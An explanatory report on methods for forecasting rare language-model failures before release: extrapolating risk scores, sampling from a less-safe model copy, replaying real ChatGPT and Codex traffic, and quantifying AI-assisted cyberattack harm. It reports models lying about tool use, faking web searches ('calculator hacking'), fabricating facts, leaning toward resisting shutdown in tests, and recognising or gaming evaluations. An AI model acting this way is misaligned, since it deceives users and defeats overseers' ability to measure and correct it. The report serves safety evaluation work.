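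The researchers use the line to forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries the model will receive. For a day of the example agent's traffic, it is about 1 in 260. Behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 780, it is one in a million, or about ten queries a day. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers every query once:

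1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The total risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. In the example, the riskiest 1% of a day's queries would together produce about 0.6 fraudulent messages on average, so the chance of at least one is a little under 50%. The worst query contributes less than a hundredth of that total. Most of it comes from tens of thousands of queries that each have between a one in a million and a one in 15,000 chance of producing a fraudulent message.

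### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 pieces of dangerous technical information, all designed to make an AI model reveal it. They fitted the line to sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecasts with the measured values. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

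The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. Anthropic's short summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives 86%, but this covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average.

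The researchers also tested a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for the extremes. It performed worse and underestimated the worst-query risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates matter most because they give a developer false confidence. Even a perfect line would underestimate about 63% of the time, because that is how often the worst of n queries is riskier than the one-in-n level. The 34% rate therefore suggests that the fitted lines tended to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error.

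The gap was wider for behaviour frequency, where the straight line was off by a factor of six or seven on average and the baseline by a factor of 2,000 or more. For aggregate risk, the straight line was off by a factor of about 20 on average and the baseline by a factor of about 300.

When Jones and colleagues instead measured elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling, using Claude 3.5 Haiku and up to 10,000 queries, their estimates of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The cases that interested them most were those where no test query had more than a 50% chance of failure but a later one did, which the method predicted 75% of the time.

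They also tested whether standing instructions, such as "you are a health assistant", would push a model towards seeking power or resisting shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The straight-line forecasts of the worst probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When they averaged the answers over sets of ten questions, the straight-line forecasts had no clear advantage. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does in open-ended work.

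These forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test. The developer of the example agent would be extrapolating ten times further than anyone has checked, from 1,000 queries to 10 million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but confirming this would take millions or billions of queries. Anthropic's summary compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down. Lakes often have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and ten measurements near the surface would miss it. The ten highest scores also vary by chance from one test set to the next, and a small test set may not reach the part of the curve where the straight line applies.

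### Sampling from a less safe copy

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure elicitation probabilities without asking each query thousands of times. The probability they wanted was the chance that a query gets any harmful answer, however that answer is worded.

They first showed that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a standard test set, with no tricks to get round the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

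Their solution is importance sampling, an established way to estimate the chance of rare events. The researchers make an altered copy of the model that misbehaves often, sample answers from the copy, and then correct for the alteration. Each harmful answer counts only as much as the original model's probability of writing it divided by the copy's:

estimate = (1/k) × the sum, over the harmful answers, of P_original(answer) / P_copy(answer)

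Suppose that, for one query, the example agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of writing a fraudulent message and an altered copy has a 1-in-2 chance. In the simplest case, each fraudulent message from the copy has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the number of answers sampled, k, is 500, the copy would write about 250 fraudulent messages, and the estimate would be 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the agent's true chance. If the developer had sampled 500 answers from the agent itself, the chance of seeing no fraud would have been 95%.

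Angell and colleagues make the copy by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly removing it so that the copy refuses less often. If the copy differs too much from the original, a few answers with enormous weights will dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore blend the two models' probabilities at each token and switch to the original after the first few tokens. An automatic search on a tenth of the queries picks the settings.

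The method matched brute-force estimates using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But the brute-force check used 10,000 answers per query, which gives only a rough estimate for events that rare, and the researchers left out queries where it found no harmful answers. The method sometimes gives far smaller estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, which no sampling run could confirm.

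Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, report a larger reduction in rollouts on one small model, Qwen 3 4B. They blend the model with a less safe version in varying proportions, measure how often the blends comply with harmful requests, and extend the trend to the original model. They tested how well the method separated requests that succeed at least once in 100,000 tries from those that never do, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately. The straight-line trend is also only an observed pattern and may not hold for other models.

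### Predicting the risk of unseen queries

Angell and colleagues then tested whether the estimate for one request also holds for similar requests. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. The rewording often changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the riskiest of the 25 versions raised Phi-4's estimated chance from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who tests only one phrasing of each request could therefore miss most of the risk.

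The researchers could use risk estimates for many queries to predict the risk of others. If F(τ) is the fraction of test queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a risk above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. For example, if 1% of test queries have a risk above τ, 100 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one. The researchers randomly put 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries in a test group and the rest in a "deployment" group. Predictions from the test group closely matched the results in the deployment group.

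This was a fairly easy test. With 25 versions of each request and a random split, nearly every request appeared in both groups, so the "unseen" queries were mostly new wordings of requests the researchers had already measured. The formula also uses only observed risks, so if τ is higher than any risk in the test group, F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero. This is the mistake the rule of three is meant to prevent. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the extrapolation method of Jones and colleagues, which could address this problem.

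### Too high or too low

A developer choosing between these methods also has to decide whether it is worse to underestimate or overestimate the risk. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several methods on small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for inputs triggering the event often found none and estimated its probability as zero. A method from Wu and Hilton's earlier *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events.

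Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If there are six stages and one case in ten passes each, the event's probability is one in a million, but no stage needs a large sample. This method was usually the most accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the method that overestimated could score better. They conclude that auditors looking for catastrophic risks may prefer an estimate that errs on the high side, while a developer who can tolerate few false alarms may not.

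### When the test differs from real use

Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. When they don't, a problem known as distribution shift, the forecast can be badly wrong. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the example agent's real conversations involves a new kind of payment app, and that the agent sends the money to the wrong person in 1% of them. It would then make this mistake ten times a day. A random sample of 1,000 real conversations has a 90% chance of containing none with the new app, and a test set written before the app came out can't contain any. Without such conversations in the test set, the forecast can't account for these failures, because it is based on a line fitted to the scores of other queries.

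Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the power law may reflect how widely the risk varies between the prompts in a collection more than how a model behaves in any one situation. If so, the line must be fitted again for each new collection of prompts. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries resemble future ones closely enough, and suggest building test sets from earlier usage or a small trial release. Replaying real traffic through an unreleased model also tests it on past queries.

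The estimate also depends on whether failures are independent. The example agent's faulty update affects all 10 million conversations at once, so no number of clean tests run before the update can put an upper limit on its probability.

### Attackers who adapt

The forecasts treat queries as random draws, but an attacker chooses them. Someone who finds a query that works 1% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 tries. Angell and colleagues point out that people trying to break a model's safeguards could often do better by repeating a promising query than by searching for new ones. An attacker can also use each refusal to improve the next query. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt, so their worst-query risk describes the worst query that turns up by chance. A persistent attacker may find a riskier one.

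Developers can search for bad queries using software that keeps changing a prompt until the model misbehaves. Jones and colleagues note that this search can also err, either by turning up failures so unusual that no user would ever trigger them or by missing real ones because it looks in the wrong place. A developer could use the search to show that a failure is possible and the forecast to estimate how often ordinary use would produce it.

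### The judge of outputs

Angell and colleagues used language models to judge which outputs were failures, because people can't read millions of answers, and they acknowledge that these judges make mistakes. These mistakes matter more when failures are rare. If the example agent writes a fraudulent message once in 100,000 conversations and the judge wrongly flags one honest message in 1,000, about 99% of the flagged messages will be honest. People can recheck the flagged messages, but nobody rechecks the ones the judge passed.

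Missed failures also weaken the rule of three. If the judge catches only half of them, the ceiling on the failure rate after n clean tests doubles from 3/n to 6/n. When a study reports that a drug caused no serious side effects, the medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. With AI systems, a capable misaligned model might also produce harmful outputs that the judge can't recognise, and extra sampling wouldn't help with that.

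The example agent is harder to judge than a chatbot because it acts over a whole conversation. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from small models that don't reason at length before replying. They describe how to extend their method to longer conversations by simulating the user, but this adds another way the test can differ from real use. Their method also needs access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator can't use it on a closed model without the developer's cooperation.

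### From bad outputs to harm

Even an accurate failure rate doesn't measure harm, since ten wrong payments of $5 give the same rate as ten of $50,000. Estimating expected harm takes a separate analysis, because losses can be fat-tailed and harm also depends on uplift (how much the system adds to what people could already do) and on safeguards such as the bank's fraud checks.

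## Can a release be simulated before it happens?

A developer whose product is already in use can partly simulate its next release. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, takes conversations that people had with its current model and has an unreleased model write the next reply. This reduces distribution shift, because the test queries come from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method deployment simulation. They forecast how often new models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave, then measured how often the models did.

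### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Auditing software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers weren't already tracking.
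4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix a set of grading instructions for each item and count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, they apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a customer asked the example agent to get a refund on a pair of boots. The agent wrote to the shop, the shop offered half, and the customer told the agent to try again. To test a new model, the developer gives it the conversation up to that point. If the new model invents a lawsuit to frighten the shop, the grader records a fraudulent message. If 100,000 replayed conversations produce 30 such messages, the developer forecasts the same rate after release, which is 3,000 a day at 10 million conversations a day.

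The simulation stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how the customer or the shop would respond. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns, but this didn't improve their estimates much. The new model also has to continue a conversation that the old model began, and it might have handled the first few messages differently.

### What OpenAI replayed

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first.

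The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments and traffic from other companies' software, so the rates describe only part of what people do with the models. Someone planning a crime may also be more likely to turn off data sharing, which would keep their conversations out of the sample.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved unacceptable content or mishandled sensitive conversations, such as hate speech or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine included inventing the results of a web search and falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded the replies.

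### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method with Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI already used in its system cards, made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The test covers nine of the content categories, which gave 27 changes to predict over three releases.

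In 13 of the 27 cases, the rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. In three of the six cases Challenging Prompts missed, the old and new models both had a failure rate of 0% on prompts about extremism, so the test made no prediction. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

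Thirteen cases is a small sample, but one example from GPT-5.4 shows why difficult prompts can mislead. The model gave no unsafe answers to the difficult prompts about non-violent crime. The researchers converted this into a forecast of 0.7 unsafe replies per 100,000, based on the relationship between scores and real rates in earlier releases. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4. Users asked about non-violent crime in many ways that the prompt collection didn't cover.

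### Predicting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the method's median error as a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Some of the errors were much larger, as these forecasts for GPT-5.4 show:

| Behaviour (rate per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
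|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The simulation predicted that it would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. If the example agent had the same rates, its developer would expect 170 cases a day and get 3,520. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low for 12 of the 20 behaviours and too high for 7.

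A method that takes much less work is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that simulation would beat this baseline. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the counts they later observed. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so if neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

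The average depends heavily on the most common behaviours. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its large loss on fabricating facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. It was closer than the baseline for 8 of those 11 behaviours but for only 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours the simulation, because the baseline forecasts no change and so must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for every behaviour in the first group. A developer also can't tell before release which behaviours will change that much. Still, developers most need warning about large changes, and the baseline can never predict them.

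### Where the errors came from

A replay can mispredict a new model's behaviour because people use the model differently than in the replayed conversations, or because the replay conditions differ from those in the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any difference between those replays and the model's real behaviour had to come mainly from the replay conditions.

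Most of the largest errors came from imperfect replay conditions. The researchers calculate that with perfect replay conditions, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the replay was imperfect mainly because they used different software from what runs ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. The 2.5 is a best case, since it comes from one release that resembled the one before it.

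Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week while a single model was in use. For a typical behaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. The researchers think they should have replayed only the most recent conversations. However, OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

### How blind the forecasts were

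The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real-world results until the next day. OpenAI therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome, but partly after the release.

After seeing the results, the researchers also corrected two mistakes. One had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was, and the other had made the assumption of no change look worse. The p-value for the comparison with Challenging Prompts changed at each stage:

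| Forecasts | Behaviours where simulation beat Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Updated after release, before seeing results | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| With both mistakes corrected | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the last result can't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

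### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

The audit in step three is meant to find problems that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that auditing simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT over the whole period, so the audit has passed one test, on a fairly common behaviour. The same behaviour later produced the largest forecasting error, so a simulation can reveal a problem without measuring it well.

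The researchers audited 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new misbehaviour. They calculated that an audit of this size should catch any new misbehaviour that occurs in at least one reply in 35,000, assuming the software notices anything that appears ten times or more. A slightly rarer failure could still happen nearly 300 times a day, even if the example agent gave only one reply per conversation.

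The graders limit the audit too. They often judge deception by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If a future model hides its intentions or reasons less openly, the graders may miss the deception. Because the researchers use the same graders before and after release, the graders would miss it both times, and the forecast would still look accurate.

### Models that recognise a test

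Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If this changes the model's behaviour, its test results may not match what it does in use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about graders or oversight instead of the task itself. OpenAI found that this reasoning increased while it trained o3 and later models to be more capable.

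Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model judge whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. They searched the original model's chain of thought for metagaming and for statements that it was in an alignment test.

| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
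|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% | 99–100% |
| Chain of thought mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1–27% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 1–29% |

Features such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py" made conventional tests easy to spot. The real conversations that the model mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

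On all three measures, awareness was slightly lower in the simulation than in real use. A reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that the gap arises because tool errors and other surprises make models suspicious.

These figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. A different model might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. Reading the chain of thought reveals only the suspicions a model writes down.

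Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model behave better in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that metagamed a lot respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it didn't accurately predict how often they would respect warnings.

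### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions as well as answering, is harder to replay. Suppose the old version of the example agent checked the price of boots at one shop, and the new version tries another. The old conversation contains no response from the second shop. If the developer lets the new model contact the real shop, it could place a bad order or send a threatening message during the test, causing the harm the developer is trying to predict.

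OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model write the responses that the tools would have given. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4. They used these to simulate Codex running on GPT-5.5. They gave the second model four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, including its tool results and any errors
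- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of tool responses from other conversations
- access to network services that let it read data but not change anything

To test the result, they showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. This judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of the four kinds of help, and 49.5% of the time when it used all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge was based on GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might still detect the difference. OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation, and that newer models may recognise simulated environments that earlier ones did not.

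When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 and simulated tools, they found rates of misbehaviour similar to those in real use. For GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted more misbehaviour in most categories, and OpenAI included a section on replayed internal traffic in the model's system card. Simulations like this estimate how often a model will misbehave, but the developer still has to decide which rates are acceptable.

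OpenAI has also used the method on newer models. In September 2026, it reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison doesn't show how often either model misbehaves. By the rule of three, a failure that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still occur in up to one task in 18,000. OpenAI also says in the system card that evaluation awareness limits what the alignment results show. The company monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools.

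### Replays without private data

ChatGPT conversations are private, so outside researchers can't replay them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had received free access to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

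Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private ChatGPT conversations, but still useful. Williams and colleagues found that the WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for the ChatGPT ones. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave less, where guessing would give 50%. Testing with WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

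Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty rose about threefold, because the grader often needs to know what the model privately concluded.

Sheahan and Carroll report that WildChat did worst on the six behaviours most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. This is hard to reconcile with their average of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, which include those six, so they probably calculated the two figures differently. WildChat's weakness on these behaviours makes sense, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

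Public data also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four AI companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for serious misalignment in invented scenarios. The two rankings of those 11 models were nearly identical.

The agreement could mean that a model's behaviour when the stakes are high can be predicted from everyday chats. Sheahan and Carroll think it could also mean that both rankings mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as inventing facts. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. A second judge, o3, gave almost the same ranking, but it is also an OpenAI model.

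### Rare failures and new uses

A simulation can only reveal failures that occur in the replayed conversations. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it. By the rule of three, the developer would have to replay 30 million to be fairly sure of seeing it at least once. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For the example agent, a behaviour at that rate would occur at least 50 times a day.

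Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling, in which the developer replays more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong. OpenAI's LASER tool uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to find data worth evaluating. A developer could also extrapolate from the riskiest replays to rarer failures.

These methods can only test situations that past conversations could contain. Suppose the new version of the example agent can open credit accounts. Few customers will have asked the old version to do this, and those who did will have stopped when it refused. The new version might open accounts in the wrong name, but replaying old conversations would almost never reveal this. Old conversations also won't include the messages that fraudsters will write once they learn what the new version can do.

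The four GPT-5 releases don't test this problem well, because each model resembled the one before it. Williams and colleagues caution that their results aren't evidence that the method can handle a sudden jump in model capabilities. A replay also can't show how shops, rival agents and customers would adapt to millions of copies of a new agent. Researchers study those adaptations by simulating many agents together.

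OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes new failures caused by a new ability. During limited internal use of a model that OpenAI had trained to work on long tasks, staff saw failures that the existing pre-release tests had not captured, and the company paused access. It then built new tests, began monitoring whole tasks and gave users more control before restoring limited access. A more persistent model has more chances to do something unwanted, and a simulation that replays one reply at a time from conversations with less persistent models would probably miss many of the resulting failures.

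## How does one get from a model's behaviour to expected harm?

The example agent's developer might learn by simulating a release that the agent will write 3,000 fraudulent messages a day. Analysts turn that rate into an amount of harm by listing the steps in between, such as recipients believing the messages and their banks letting the payments through, and estimating a number for each.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

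Engineers call this method probabilistic risk assessment. It rose to prominence in the Apollo space programme, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), and the nuclear, chemical and aerospace industries now use it. It turns Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios into a calculation, usually with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches forward to the possible outcomes, while a fault tree starts with a bad outcome and works back to its causes.

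Take the faulty update that makes the example agent order the wrong item all day, once in a thousand days, at a cost of $200 million. Suppose that ten faulty updates actually appear in a thousand days and that a check before launch catches nine of them. The developer now adds an alarm that stops the agent within an hour in four cases out of five. The event tree has three endings:

| What happens to the faulty update | Times in 1,000 days | Loss each time | Expected loss in 1,000 days |
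|---|---|---|---|
| The check catches it | 9 | $0 | $0 |
| The alarm stops the agent within an hour | 0.8 | $8.3 million | $6.7 million |
| It runs all day | 0.2 | $200 million | $40 million |

The total expected loss is $46.7 million, or about $47,000 a day, compared with $200,000 a day without the alarm. The worst outcome happens about once every 14 years and accounts for 86% of the total.

A fault tree gives the same figure by working backwards from the outcome. The agent runs wrongly all day only if an update is faulty, the check misses it and the alarm fails, so the analyst multiplies 10 by 1/10 by 1/5 and gets 0.2. This works only if the alarm still has a one-in-five chance of failing once the check has failed. If whatever makes the check fail also makes the alarm fail every time, the alarm prevents nothing and such days happen five times as often. When either of two independent causes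 is enough, the combined chance is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

### Adapting the method to AI

Wisakanto and colleagues think the usual way of estimating an engineered system's risk doesn't work for AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails and combine the rates. A neural network has no such parts, and it can fail in ways that nobody has diagrammed. They therefore compare assessing it to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running.

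The method lists what the AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which areas of life it could affect, rather than listing its parts. Assessors take each item in turn and imagine it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach while everything else stays the same. They look for harm both from the system's mistakes and from things it does well. The example agent could harm a shopkeeper by misreading a refund policy or by being extremely good at wearing people down.

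The assessors then trace a path from each hazard to a harm and estimate the chance of each step. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

Wisakanto and colleagues place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, most of them at least a factor of ten wide, and one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. They prefer bands because exact probabilities would suggest a precision that nobody has. The uncertainty grows quickly as steps are combined. If each of three steps has a chance between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the chance of all three is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million.

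A standard table converts likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the summary shows the highest level that any scenario received. This keeps a severe risk from being averaged out, but the summary does not show how many risks there are. Fifty independent scenarios that each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster have a 39% chance of causing at least one, yet the summary would be the same as for one such scenario. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice the difference.

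Wisakanto and colleagues chose to cover many risks roughly instead of a few precisely. They put the method into a spreadsheet, which was still in early user testing when they published. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, instead built detailed models of one kind of harm.

### Four numbers multiplied together

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they used the same formula:

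expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each attempt one kind of attack 10 times a year, that 5% of attempts succeed and that each success costs the victim $200,000. That makes 1,000 attempts, 50 successes and $10 million in damage a year. Now suppose AI draws in 20 more groups, lets each group make 15 attempts a year and raises the success rate to 8%.

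| | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 10 | 5% | $200,000 | $10 million |
| With AI | 120 | 15 | 8% | $200,000 | $28.8 million |
| Increase | ×1.2 | ×1.5 | ×1.6 | ×1 | ×2.88 |

The harm nearly triples, although no single factor doubles. Murray and colleagues work out each factor's share of the increase by comparing the logarithms of the multipliers, because these add up to the logarithm of the overall multiplier. Here the higher success rate accounts for 44% of the change, the extra attempts for 38% and the extra groups for 17%.

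An attacker must get through every stage of an attack, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances at each stage. Five stages with a 55% chance each give about 5% overall. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 60%, the overall chance is nearly 8%. This slight improvement at every stage produces the largest share of the uplift in the example, though less than half of it.

### The six steps of the SaferAI method

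SaferAI explains the general procedure in a companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

To choose scenarios, the researchers combined kinds of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 combinations by one count, and cut these down to nine. The nine range from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers kept only realistic attacks that had been common in the past and where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

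To model each scenario, the researchers divided it into the four factors and split the chance of success into stages, using a public catalogue of what attackers need to achieve. Adding stages makes each estimate easier but also makes the model more likely to omit another way for an attack to succeed.

The baseline estimates of harm without AI came from police and government figures, security companies and past cases, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. A specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether this review worked, the researchers gave one reviewer a model with 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and one model. The main difficulty is that nobody has good data on success rates, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide their losses.

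To measure AI ability, the team needed benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that the best models hadn't already mastered. They chose Cybench, which has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. Neither tests how well a model can deceive people, although several of the nine scenarios depend on deception.

For each factor, the researchers picked about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. They asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI model that could reliably do a given task but none harder, and to estimate the number of attackers or their chance of success. The answers link any benchmark score to an estimate of each factor, including scores that no model has reached yet.

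**Combining the estimates.** Every estimate comes with a range, so the researchers used Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. One draw for the invented attack might be 90 groups, 12 attempts, a 4% chance and $150,000, for a harm of $6.5 million. Another might be 140 groups, 20 attempts, 10% and $400,000, for a harm of $112 million. All the factors in a draw come from the same expert, so that a pessimist's figures stay together. After thousands of draws, the analyst can see how often the harm exceeds any given amount.

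In SaferAI's models, the spread of results shows how unsure the experts are about the average annual cost, but leaves out how much costs vary from year to year. If 10% of the draws exceed $100 million, there is a 10% chance that the average annual cost is above that, and the chance that a single year's cost is above it could be much higher.

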